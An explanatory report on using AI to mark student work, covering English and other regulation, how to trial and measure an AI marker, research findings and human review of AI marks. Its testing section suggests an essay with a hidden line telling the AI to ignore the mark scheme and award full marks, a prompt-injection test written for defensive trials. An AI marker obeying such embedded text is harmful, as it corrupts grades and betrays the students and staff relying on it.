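For school exams and other regulated qualifications in England, the rule set by the regulator, Ofqual, is stricter than data protection law. In September 2023, Ofqual wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and award qualifications, to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons in a policy paper the following April. The regulations require human judgement in marking decisions, and potential bias, inaccuracy and lack of transparency could make the results unfair.

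Better software could weaken the second ground but not the first. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*, a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor, which begins "A person who undertakes marking". An AI marker wouldn't be a person however accurate it became, so Ofqual would have to change its rules before AI could mark alone. Gateway Qualifications also points out that the rule covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

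The rule doesn't stop a computer from marking multiple-choice answers. Ofqual distinguishes AI from software that applies marking rules set by human experts and cannot adapt beyond them.

The rule leaves open how much a person has to do before the AI stops being the "sole" marker. If Williamson is right that automatic approval leaves the AI as the decision-maker, an exam board could not satisfy the rule by having an examiner glance at the AI's mark and confirm it, even though the examiner would have taken part in some sense.

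On 16 July 2026 Ofqual published an updated version of its policy paper. Three government ministers, including the Business and Trade Secretary, had asked for the update, and its introduction gives more space to efficiency, productivity and growth. The new version covers awarding organisations' use of AI and students' use of it. Yet Ofqual stated that its approach "remains the same", as quoted in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

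### Coursework and the dispute of November 2026

Teachers mark much of the coursework for GCSEs and A levels, and the exam boards then check samples of their marking. The boards' joint body, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), sets the common rules. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets each school decide whether its teachers may use AI to help mark, once it has thought carefully about data privacy. The AI can't be the sole marker. A teacher must review the work "in its entirety", decide what mark it deserves regardless of the AI tool's output, and remain responsible for that mark.

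This is much clearer than a ban on sole marking because it specifies what the person has to do. A teacher who reads only the AI's summary of an essay breaks the rule, as does a department that reads only a sample of essays. But JCQ doesn't say whether the teacher should decide on a mark before seeing the AI's. A teacher could follow the guidance by reading every page, but already know that the AI gave the essay 16 out of 20.

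In November 2026 the guidance caused a public row. *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala recounting a Mail on Sunday report, presents it as a new permission that JCQ had introduced quietly. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London school that bans AI marking, called the guidance absurd. He objected that teachers could use any chatbot, that nobody had trained them to mark with one, and that no evidence showed that mainstream chatbots were fit for the job. He also asked how teachers could forbid pupils to use AI while using it themselves, and said that the guidance contradicted the Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, who had told Parliament that she didn't think AI had a place in marking.

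Permission to use AI in marking wasn't new, since it was already in JCQ's guidance of April 2025. Van Reyk also understated the condition of human oversight when he called it small, because a teacher who has to read all the work loses most of the time AI might save. His complaint about tools and training is stronger. The guidance on marking contains no list of approved tools and no instruction to test a tool before using it, so a school that permits AI marking has to choose and test tools on its own initiative.

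In reply, JCQ said its guidance was in line with the regulator's position and that AI would not be the "primary or sole" means of marking. That wording is slightly stricter than the 2025 text, which rules out AI only as the sole marker, but a teacher who actually decides each mark satisfies both versions. The Department for Education likewise said that AI could reduce teachers' workload but couldn't be the main way of deciding marks.

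Some of this coursework may not last much longer. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent on 18 November, the chief regulator announced that proposals to change coursework in A level history and the three A level English qualifications would follow soon. The reason was that students' use of AI, rather than teachers', has made it hard to tell whether long pieces written without supervision are the students' own work.

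### Universities and academic judgement

Ofqual doesn't regulate degrees, so its rule doesn't stop an English university from letting AI mark an essay alone. However, the university might lose its protection against complaints about the mark. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales, but under the Higher Education Act 2004 it can't consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. It can consider whether the university broke its own marking procedure, but not whether a student's essay deserved a 64.

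Jim Dickinson argues in the Wonkhe article *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that AI marking puts this protection at risk. The OIA defines academic judgement as judgement on a matter where the opinion of an academic expert is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify just because an academic made it. The OIA can look into who or what decided a mark, because that is a question of fact.

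An MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation, which the university denied. The OIA found it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had marked the work than to the result of an AI detection tool. If AI had been an official part of the process, the marker's account would have been different, and Dickinson suspects that the university's defence would have been too.

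His argument is convincing for marks that no academic has really considered. The risk is smaller when a lecturer has read the essay and reached a view, because that view is still an expert's even if the AI's number influenced it. A student would also find that influence hard to prove.

A university might reply that its experts exercised their judgement when they wrote the mark scheme and tested the AI. That argument works well for a multiple-choice test but less well for essays, because the better the university shows that software can judge essays, the harder it is to claim that an expert's opinion was essential. Even if the argument failed, the OIA would be unlikely to award marks itself. It would more likely require the university to explain how it arrived at the mark and ask an academic to mark the work again.

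### Two lighter systems: Ohio and Australia

The United States has no national equivalent of the AI Act and leaves much to states and school districts. Ohio's 2025 budget law required every public school district to adopt a policy on AI by 1 July 2026 but left the rules on grading to the districts, so one can forbid AI grading while the next encourages it. An Ohio student who wants to know whether a person must check her grade has to start with her district's policy.

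Federal law adds little for a student who thinks an AI got her grade wrong. Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, parents can ask a school to correct an inaccurate record, and students take over that right at 18 or when they enter college. They can use it to correct a B that somebody typed as a D, but not to argue that the essay deserved a B. This gives American schools a protection similar to the one English universities have.

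In the 2023 Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools, Australia's education ministers agreed that teachers and school leaders should keep control of decisions and remain accountable for them. People in the school community should also be able to question an AI tool's output and any decision that relies on it. The framework is not a law, carries no fines, and has no equivalent of the EU's list of high-risk uses.

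From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's federal Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies which decisions they leave to computer programs, or base substantially on a program's output, if those decisions significantly affect people. This will apply to many private schools. State schools generally come under state privacy laws instead.

### Four cases

Suppose a teacher in Lyon gives her class ten practice questions on fractions. An AI system marks the answers and explains the mistakes, and nothing goes on a report.

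The scores don't count, so on the Commission's reading the system isn't high-risk and needs no exemption. They don't affect anyone significantly, so Article 22 doesn't apply either. The school still has ordinary data protection duties, such as keeping the answers secure. If the system is a chatbot, its provider must make sure pupils know they are dealing with AI. A school in Leeds would reach much the same result, but would consult England's product safety standards for classroom AI before anything on marking.

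The answer changes if the teacher in Lyon uses the scores to decide who moves up to a more advanced class. The system is then helping to assess what level of education a pupil should receive, which Annex III lists as a separate high-risk use.

*Feedback on an essay draft* starts out the same way. In an ordinary lesson, an AI comment that a paragraph lacks evidence is formative, and the student can ignore it. That could change if the software also gives a provisional grade that the teacher later uses, which in the EU would make it high-risk, or if the draft is A level coursework.

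In that second situation, the problem is the student's use of AI, and it remains even if a teacher checks the comments. Under JCQ's rules, the student must acknowledge the tool, keep an uneditable copy of her questions and the output, and briefly explain how she used them. She gets no credit where the AI's help means she hasn't met the marking criteria independently. Passing off the AI's rewriting as her own is malpractice, and the penalties include disqualification. A school that offers a feedback tool in lessons should therefore tell students when to stop using it.

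Suppose a teacher at a school in Leeds is deciding the *coursework mark* for an A level history essay. The mark counts towards a regulated qualification, so Ofqual's ban on sole AI marking and JCQ's guidance both apply. The school has to decide whether to allow AI marking and whether it can lawfully put students' essays into the tool. The teacher then reads the whole essay and decides the mark. If she does that properly, a person is meaningfully involved and the UK's rules on automated decisions don't apply. She should also check JCQ's *Instructions for conducting non-examination assessments (GCE & GCSE specifications)*, whose current edition took effect on 1 September 2026.

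At a school in Utrecht, the same AI would be high-risk from December 2027 if it proposed a mark that went towards the final grade, even if a teacher made the decision. Software that only looked for odd patterns in marks after the teacher had settled them all might qualify for the exemption for systems that review earlier decisions. Software that marked every essay separately and compared its marks with hers would be less likely to qualify, because it would be evaluating each student and so probably profiling them.

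The rules for the *final exam mark* depend most on who awards it. An exam board can't let AI alone mark an A level physics paper, but it could use AI to check its examiners' marks.

A public university in Belgium would have to comply with Article 22 straight away. Unless an exception applied, a person would need to be meaningfully involved in deciding every mark, so reading a sample would not be enough. From December 2027, the university would also have to meet all the high-risk duties for any newly introduced AI marker, including appointing trained overseers, keeping logs, notifying students and assessing the effect on their rights.

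An English university has the most freedom of the three. Data protection law would generally let it use AI alone to mark a final exam if it told students about the decision and gave them the chance to comment, contest the mark and have a person intervene. Its own regulations might still require a human examiner. If they didn't, and a student complained, the university would find it hard to call the mark an academic judgement until an academic had read the script.

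## Testing an AI marker before anyone relies on it

A department considering an AI marker has to run its own trial, on scripts like the ones it wants the AI to mark. It can't rely on the supplier's accuracy figure, because that figure comes from other students' answers to other questions.

### The steps of a trial

1. Choose scripts that represent the real work, with the same types of question, the same mix of handwriting and typing, and every level of quality. A random sample of 100 may contain only two or three fails, so add some. Leave out any script that somebody used to write or adjust the AI's instructions, because the AI will look better on those than it is.
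2. Have two people mark every script independently, without seeing the student's name, each other's marks or the AI's. A third person settles large differences. Keep the original marks too, because the gap between the two people shows how much agreement anyone could expect from the AI.
3. Write down what result would be good enough before looking at any results. The professional guidelines that Williamson reviews set no single pass mark for AI markers, so the department has to choose and justify its own.
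4. Run the AI several times, on different days, exactly as staff will use it. If it will mark each script only once in real use, judge its accuracy on single runs and use the others to see how much its marks vary.
5. Compare the AI's marks with the human marks, using more than one measure.
6. Look separately at scripts near grade boundaries and at different groups of students.
7. Try odd answers, and answers written to trick the AI.
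8. Repeat the trial after every model update, and whenever somebody changes the prompt or the mark scheme.

Testing an AI marker is a lot of work. Two people who each read 100 essays of 1,500 words read 300,000 words between them. Williamson cites researchers who would check an automated marker on every new exam, because it may do well on one set of questions and badly on the next. They admit that this gives up much of the saving from automation. That much checking would be excessive for a weekly quiz, but it seems justified for a grade that decides who gets a degree.

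### Four measures, worked out on 100 scripts

Suppose two teachers have agreed a grade for each of 100 scripts, and the AI has graded the same scripts.

| | AI: fail | AI: pass | AI: distinction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers: fail | 8 | 11 | 1 | 20 |
| Teachers: pass | 2 | 41 | 7 | 50 |
| Teachers: distinction | 0 | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of scripts that got the same grade from both markers. Here it is 8 + 41 + 22 = 71 out of 100, or 71 per cent. With only 100 scripts, the true figure could plausibly be from 62 to 80 per cent. Exact agreement also treats a near miss the same as a huge error, and it can make a useless marker look better than it is, since an AI that passed everybody would score 50 per cent.

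The *mean difference* is the AI's average grade minus the teachers' average grade. If a fail counts as 1, a pass as 2 and a distinction as 3, the AI's average is 2.20 and the teachers' is 2.10, so the AI is 0.10 of a grade more generous on average. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the mean difference doesn't show that the AI graded 19 scripts too high and 10 too low.

*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relationship). To calculate it, we find how far each script's human mark is above or below the human average, and do the same for the AI's marks. Multiplying the two differences for each script and averaging the results gives 0.27 here. We then divide by both *standard deviations*, which measure how widely each set of marks spreads around its average. These are 0.7 for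 the teachers and 0.6 for the AI, so the correlation is 0.27 ÷ (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.64. Some studies instead use rank correlation, which measures only how closely two markers agree on the order of the scripts.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* measures agreement while correcting for chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² ÷ (k − 1)²

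Here *k* is the number of grades, and *O* is the number of scripts that the teachers gave grade *i* and the AI gave grade *j*. *E* is the number we would expect in that cell if the AI had assigned its grades at random, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. The weight *w* is 0 when the grades match, ¼ when they are one grade apart and 1 when they are two apart.

In the table, the grades differ by one on 28 scripts and by two on one script, so the top of the fraction is 28 × ¼ + 1 = 8. By chance, they would differ by one on 50 scripts and by two on 9, so the bottom is 50 × ¼ + 9 = 21.5. Kappa is 1 − 8 ÷ 21.5 = 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

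On a common scale, which AlGhamdi (2026) uses in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System for Handwritten University Exams*, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Yet this AI passed 12 of the 20 students whom the teachers failed. None of the four measures shows this, so a department should always look at the full table as well.

### Adding three marks to every script

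Suppose the AI gives marks out of 100, with a pass at 40 and a distinction at 70, and its marks have a correlation of 0.70 with the teachers' marks. Adding 3 to every AI mark also raises the AI's average by 3, so each mark stays the same distance from the average. Correlation depends only on these distances, so it is still exactly 0.70.

Every script on 37, 38 or 39 now passes, and every script on 67, 68 or 69 gets a distinction. If there are four scripts in the lower range and nine in the upper, 13 students move up a grade. If nine of those students already had the right grade and the other four were one grade too low, exact agreement falls from 71 to 66 per cent, and kappa from 0.63 to 0.58.

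The mean difference in marks would show the problem at once, because it rises by exactly 3. A constant error is also easy to fix by subtracting it. Recent studies of essay marking have found errors that are much harder to fix.

### Essays: plausible averages, unreliable marks

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues had five AI models mark 55 scripts from a physics course at Durham University. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words, and five people had marked it independently. The models marked the scripts without a mark scheme, then with one, and then with the scheme and five example scripts showing the human marks.

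| | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |
| AI alone | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| AI with mark scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| AI with scheme and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The last two columns compare the human markers with each other, and the models' combined mark with the human average. The examples almost closed the 14-mark gap and cut the average error to less than half the difference between two human markers. But the AI was no better at telling which scripts were stronger. Its marks had moved to where human marks usually fall, and they fell within a narrower range. An AI that gave every script 66 would probably have had a small average error too.

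The human markers barely agreed on the order of the scripts either, so the assessment produced no reliable ranking to compare the AI's with. We therefore can't conclude that AI is unable to rank physics essays. A department that used only one human marker would not have discovered this disagreement.

In other subjects, AI has been too generous on average. *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant on 50 first-year bioscience essays, chosen to cover a wide range of marks. Each model marked the essays under four prompting conditions. The human average was 66.1. Seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt gave a higher average, by up to 7.3 marks, though one of these differences was small enough to be chance. The eighth gave an average 3.6 marks lower.

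The Times Higher Education headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) is right about the average, but it would mislead a strong student. Kay and colleagues estimate that the AI would add about 16 marks to an essay that a human marked at 50, and take about 13 off one marked at 80. The two essays would then get roughly 66 and 67 from the AI.

Some of this narrowing would appear even if the AI were perfect. An essay that a human marked at 80 was probably marked a little generously, so a fairer mark would usually be lower, while for an essay marked at 50 it would usually be higher. Only one academic marked each essay, so Kay and colleagues can't separate the human markers' errors from the AI's.

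The largest of these essay studies, OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, used moderated human marks, which should reduce that problem. It covers 761 psychology essays from three British universities, marked by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63 per cent of essays at Cambridge (kappa 0.61), 53 per cent at Nottingham (0.42) and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan (0.33). These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used a fifth of the essays to choose the best prompts and then included those essays in the results. The AI again marked weak essays up and strong ones down, even when the prompt described the usual spread of marks and told the model to correct for its bias.

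### Exams: better agreement, with weak spots

AI does better on exams made up of short questions. AlGhamdi tested Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic, on a handwritten computer graphics exam at a Saudi university, with answers in Arabic and English. After a single instruction, the agent divided 60 papers among ten copies of itself and finished in about 45 minutes. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, had already marked 20 of the papers. On those, the AI's totals had a 0.97 correlation with AlGhamdi's and averaged 0.68 marks higher out of 20.

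Those figures are better than a lecturer should expect, because AlGhamdi calculated them from corrected marks. After comparing the marks, AlGhamdi reviewed the disagreements and changed 11 human and 7 AI marks on individual items. Eight of the human changes were towards the AI's mark. On another 15 papers, where AlGhamdi changed nothing, the correlation was still 0.95 but the AI's scores were 1.18 marks higher.

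The totals also don't show how much agreement varied between questions. Kappa was 0.98 on the multiple-choice questions, but only 0.26 and 0.15 on two items about screen refresh rates and frame rates. On those two items, the AI tended to give marks for correct definitions that didn't answer the question. On the drawing question, the AI gave the same mark as the lecturer on 11 of 20 papers.

Yeadon and colleagues found a similar contrast within physics. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, each model's marks had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.85 with the human markers' marks, rising to 0.82 to 0.89 when the model also had the official solution. On 1,400 scientific graphs, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.91. However, older AI models wrote the answers to the questions, and real students may make mistakes that are harder to mark.

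### Why the results differ

Yeadon and colleagues think the main reason is how clearly a task defines a good answer. A calculation has a right result, and a good graph has sensible axes, labels and units. An essay marker has to weigh relevance against structure and style, and two experts may reasonably weigh them differently.

Giving an AI marker a model solution helps only if the solution is correct. When the researchers gave the models deliberately wrong solutions to mark against, the average error rose from between 7 and 11 per cent of the available marks to between 22 and 38 per cent. On five of the longer questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks. One misplaced decimal point in a mark scheme could therefore lose marks for every student who got the question right.

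Accuracy also depends on the model. With no mark scheme, the average error on the physics essays ranged from 9.6 marks for Grok 4.1 to 25.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Adding the scheme made GPT-5.2 more accurate and Grok less accurate, so a prompt that improves one model's marking may worsen another's.

The way people use the tool also affects its marks. Kay and colleagues recorded their highest averages when they put all 50 essays through a single chat with only the rubric. They suspect that the marks drift upwards as the chat gets longer, but they didn't test this. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat may get the same effect.

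No general correction to AI marks will work, because AI marked the physics essays about 14 marks too low and the bioscience essays up to 7 marks too high. Even within psychology, results varied widely between universities. OPRAISE advises each institution to test the system it is considering on its own assessments.

### Grade boundaries and groups of students

Even a small average error can change the grade of a student near a boundary. The pass mark in AlGhamdi's exam was 10 out of 20. Given the spread of differences between the AI's marks and the lecturer's, a student whom the lecturer would give 9 has about a one in three chance of passing on the AI's mark. A department should include plenty of borderline scripts in the trial and count how many students would get a different grade, and in which direction.

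Evaluators can look for bias by subtracting the human mark from the AI's mark for each script and comparing the average difference between groups. Williamson describes a study that made this comparison, then repeated it after adjusting for the students' underlying human scores. The second comparison matters because AI tends to give weak essays higher marks than humans do. If one group has more weak essays, the AI will seem to favour that group even if it treats equally good essays alike.

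Unfair marking is hard to detect in a small group of students. Suppose 10 of the 100 scripts come from students writing in a second language, and the differences between AI and human marks have a standard deviation of 6. The average difference for those ten students could then be about 4 marks higher or lower than for everyone else by chance alone. The trial therefore needs extra scripts from any group the department is worried about. Even a real gap doesn't show that the AI is biased, since the human markers may be the ones treating the group unfairly.

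There is less evidence on bias in marks than on bias in feedback. *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students' Writing When It Knows Their Race* (Sparks, 2026) reports on a Stanford study in which researchers gave AI models the same 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders with different descriptions of the writer. One model corrected spelling and capital letters for a writer described as an English learner, but told a writer with no description to add evidence. According to Fox News' *Study finds more AI praise for Black students, softer treatment of females*, students described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less constructive criticism.

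The Stanford researchers used older models and didn't study marks, but an AI marker could well respond to the same information. The obvious precaution is to keep names and background details out of the prompt, though Johnson and Zhang's results suggest that the essay itself can still give clues. More reassuringly, AlGhamdi cites a study of 2,288 medical students' answers, mostly in French and English, in which the language of the answer was only weakly related to the AI's mark.

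### Odd and manipulative answers

Ordinary scripts won't show how an AI marker handles strange ones, so the testers have to write some strange scripts themselves. Williamson mentions two tests from earlier research: an essay that repeats one paragraph several times, and a short answer with its words jumbled. Williamson also points out that the mark alone doesn't show whether an AI has taken account of the whole answer. A department can check this by replacing the second half of a good essay with nonsense and seeing whether the mark drops.

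Other test answers should include:

- a correct answer that uses an unusual method or a different rounding (all five models in the physics study gave no marks for 9.361 yards, where the textbook answer was 9.4)
- an answer full of the right keywords that makes no sense
- a multiple-choice paper with a choice crossed out and replaced, which sometimes confused Claude Code
- an essay with a hidden line that tells the AI to ignore the mark scheme and give full marks.

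Students wrote the old scripts for a human reader and may write differently for software. An AI marker that did well in the trial could therefore do worse in its second year, so the department should keep comparing its marks on some live scripts with fresh human marks.

### Why agreement isn't enough for validity

The AI markers rewarded the wrong things in the psychology essays. OPRAISE found that AI marks rose with an essay's length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity, while human marks showed almost no such link. The effects were small, but a student could exploit them without learning any psychology.

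Williamson sets out four possible claims for an AI marker: that it predicts the mark a person would give, complements human judgement by covering what people judge less well, replicates what human markers do, or improves on what they do. High agreement with human marks supports only the first claim, because it doesn't show how the AI arrived at its marks, and that support is only as good as the human marks.

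A department that wants to claim more needs other evidence. One framework in the working paper groups this evidence into five areas, shown here with examples for the first-year essay on compulsory voting.

| Area | What the department could check |
|---|---|
| Fit with the construct | Does the mark rise when a lecturer improves the argument but keeps the length the same? |
| Agreement with human marks | Do the AI and two independent markers agree, including at grade boundaries? |
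| Relation to other measures | Do students with high AI marks also argue well in seminars or a later exam? |
| Generalisation | Does a student get a similar AI mark on another essay question? |
| Use and consequences | Does the AI make pass and fail decisions more accurate, and do students start padding their essays? |

The framework includes fairness in these areas, so the department should repeat most of the checks for each group of students. For generative AI, Williamson adds items from recent research, such as a record of why the department chose the model and prompt, and evidence of how much the marks vary between runs.

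Few departments could do all of this, and not every use requires it. The evidence should be strongest where the AI's mark stands alone and counts for a lot. If the AI only flags scripts for a second human marker, checking its agreement with human markers and running a few checks for bias may be enough. Testing is harder when lecturers will see the AI's marks before deciding their own, because the trial shows how often the AI is wrong but not whether lecturers will notice.

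### Repeat runs and model updates

Current models are often very consistent when they mark the same work again. In OPRAISE, three models re-marked 100 essays over five days and gave identical marks 99, 98 and 84 per cent of the time. In AlGhamdi's study, marks from two runs a week apart differed by an average of 0.78 out of 20 and by at most 2, and no student's grade changed. The drawing question was again the exception, getting the same mark both times on only 5 of 15 papers.

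A model can mark consistently but inaccurately, for example by giving a brilliant essay 67 every time. Williamson also cites a study in which settings meant to reduce randomness made some models' marks vary more.

Updating the model can change marks far more than running the same model again. GPT-5.1 Instant came out before Kay and colleagues had finished analysing GPT-4o, so they tested both. With the same rubric and prompt, and no examples, GPT-4o's average mark was 1.2 above the human average, while GPT-5.1 Instant's was 3.6 below it. If a department had switched models between two year groups, the second group would have received nearly 5 fewer marks on average for the same work.

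To catch changes in the model, the department can keep a fixed set of scripts with agreed human marks and run the AI on them before each round of marking. It should also record the exact model version and use a provider that lets it stay on that version until the round is over. If the AI's marks on the fixed set have changed, the earlier trial no longer applies. Even if they haven't, the department still needs to test the AI on some of this year's scripts, because the questions and students will be different.

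## Arranging the human check on AI marks

A trial might show that an AI marker gets 8 per cent of scripts wrong, but the number of wrong marks that reach students depends on the people who check them. Rigissa Megalokonomou of Monash Business School, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, says the standard reassurance about AI is that a human will check its work. Megalokonomou and two colleagues tested whether teachers do this well.

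### Do teachers correct a wrong AI mark?

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade one piece of student work online. Each teacher saw an exercise in their own subject, a list of which of its five answers were right, and a grade of 5 out of 10 supposedly already given by either a colleague or an AI system, chosen at random. The 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with one right answer, which deserved a 2.

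The teachers then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. This is how far they were from the correct grade, on average:

| | 5 attributed to a colleague | 5 attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Work deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Work deserved 2, so the 5 was generous | 1.94 | 1.82 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out. So, on average, the teachers removed only about half of the error when the mark was too harsh and less than 40 per cent when it was too generous, even though they could see from the list which answers were right.

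Goulas and colleagues found that for harsh grades, the remaining error was 22 per cent larger when teachers thought the grade came from AI, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. For generous grades, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Jim Dickinson, writing for Wonkhe, concludes that teachers defer to AI when its errors hurt students. That is a fair reading of the label's effect, but the bottom row of the table also shows that teachers left larger errors in place when the grade was too generous, whoever had supposedly given it, and students rarely complain about generous grades.

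Deference to harsh AI grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. These differences are uncertain, but a department's keenest AI users may not be its best checkers. The reasons for the deference are also unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing the AI as competent, but they asked about this only after the teachers had graded, and elsewhere in the paper teachers rate the AI as less able than the colleague.

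The experiment had no group of teachers who graded the work without seeing a 5. Some of the remaining error may therefore come from the teachers' own habits, such as a reluctance to give anybody a 2. Real marking is also harder, because nobody supplies a list of right answers. But these grades did not affect real students, and teachers might take more care when grades do.

Markers can be influenced by numbers other than marks, such as the score from an AI-text detector. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers the same Chinese course paper with a fictitious detector report. Teachers who saw a score of 87 per cent AI content gave the paper lower marks than those who saw 7 per cent. A teacher who thinks a chatbot wrote the paper has grounds to mark down its originality, but these teachers also gave it lower marks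 for logical structure, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. Only 16 of the teachers in the study had ever used such a detector, so experienced users might react less. Still, it seems sensible to hide detector scores until the marker has settled on a mark.

Doctors have made the opposite mistake of giving AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that this was partly why AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent evidence, when the two overlapped. A lecturer could do the same when marking an essay. If she and the AI both give it a high mark because it is fluent, their agreement is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems.

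Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can stop making these mistakes, cases should usually go either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI help. For marking, this would favour dividing the scripts between lecturers and the AI over having a lecturer review every AI mark.

Evidence from X-rays may not apply to essays, and there is little direct evidence on teachers who check real AI marks. Two registered experiments would come closer, but their registry entries describe designs and contain no findings. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* would give schoolteachers no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with reasons. Some of the AI grades would be deliberately wrong, to measure how often teachers accept good advice and reject bad advice. *Teacher Biases and AI* would have each teacher mark one real script, to test whether access to AI changes the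 marks and makes teachers more consistent with each other.

Classroom trials mostly record opinions. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried an AI grading platform. In the typical classroom, the AI graded 92 per cent of submitted work, yet the teachers distrusted its scores. One noticed that it had marked some students out of 20 and others out of 10 on the same test. Teachers evidently catch obvious faults like this one, but we can't tell from their complaints how many subtler ones they missed.

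### The Jisc pilot

The largest British trial of these arrangements shows why checking is hard to sustain. Jisc, a non-profit organisation that supports universities and colleges with digital technology, launched a year-long pilot in 2025 to test whether AI could reduce the work of marking and feedback in a way people would accept. By May 2026 it involved 38 institutions, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. They used Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, which are made for education. A separate strand examined general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

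Jisc's *AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2025) describes a pilot with few rules, though Jisc required human oversight wherever AI marked or commented on students' work. Institutions otherwise chose their own approaches. Some used the tools on live assessments, while others tried them on old student work. Some asked students for consent, and others relied on a different legal basis. Students' reactions were mixed, but tended to be better when staff assured them that a person remained central to the marking.

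Keeping a person involved proved difficult. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influences educators who are meant to review it critically. The feedback looks like a complete evaluation, so it is easy to accept. Jisc also warns of minimal checking, where someone skims the work and the feedback and clicks "next".

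Blaming this only on careless staff would be unfair, because institutions joined the pilot to save time, and they can only do that if staff trust at least some of the AI's output. A lecturer who studies every essay and then every AI comment has more to read than before.

Jisc's most promising approach is *dual marking*, its version of human-first marking. The educator reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's feedback. She then gives the AI her notes on the work and on the AI's feedback, and it writes a second draft. She concentrates on how well the work succeeds overall and what stands out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes up the detail.

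Graide learns from comments the educator has already written and suggests them for similar work, rather than using a large language model. She only has to check that each suggestion fits her earlier judgements, which should make the suggestions easier to assess. But if she misjudged an early script, Graide could repeat her mistake on later ones, and she may be slow to question a comment that sounds like her own.

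It is doubtful whether AI marking with human checks saves time. Staff had to set up the tools and learn to use them, and Jisc found that the tools worked better when staff had first written clear, detailed marking criteria. Tom Moule, who leads Jisc's work on the pilot, says in Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) that more oversight further reduces the time saved. Until someone resolves the tension between oversight and saving time, he thinks a role for AI in summative assessment is "a long way off".

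Two months later, Moule suggested in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) that the benefit might be richer and faster feedback for the same amount of work. That could be well worth having, but the pilot was meant to find a reduction in workload. A department that buys a tool to save staff hours should decide beforehand whether better feedback alone would justify keeping it.

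Jisc gathered its findings from group sessions, feedback forms and individual conversations. Its accounts don't report how much time staff saved or how many wrong marks they caught. Staff found dual marking workable, but nobody yet knows how much it improves the marks. Participants considered formative feedback the safest use, but Jisc's *Formative First* (2026) recommends human moderation even there, because misleading comments can set back a student's learning.

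### AI-first marking

In AI-first marking, the AI marks each script, and a person sees that mark before deciding whether to keep it. Researchers often propose this arrangement. *Hybridizing Educational Assessment* (Boccuzzi, Nico and Manganello) borrows it from experiments in courts, where an algorithm drafts a decision and a judge revises it. The model is purely theoretical, and the paper calls for tests of whether it works. *Auto-assessment of assessment* (Khan, Topham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for university coursework.

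AI-first marking saves time only if the reviewer doesn't read every script properly, in which case she may approve wrong marks. She is most likely to miss an error that leaves the mark plausible, such as a 58 for an essay worth 64, because a 58 gives her no reason to look again.

The software might help by showing the script first and hiding the AI's mark until the reviewer has scrolled to the end. It could also show which sentences led to each judgement and let her reverse the judgements one at a time, which gives her something specific to check. Williamson recommends that a second marker review the script if the reviewer disagrees with the AI.

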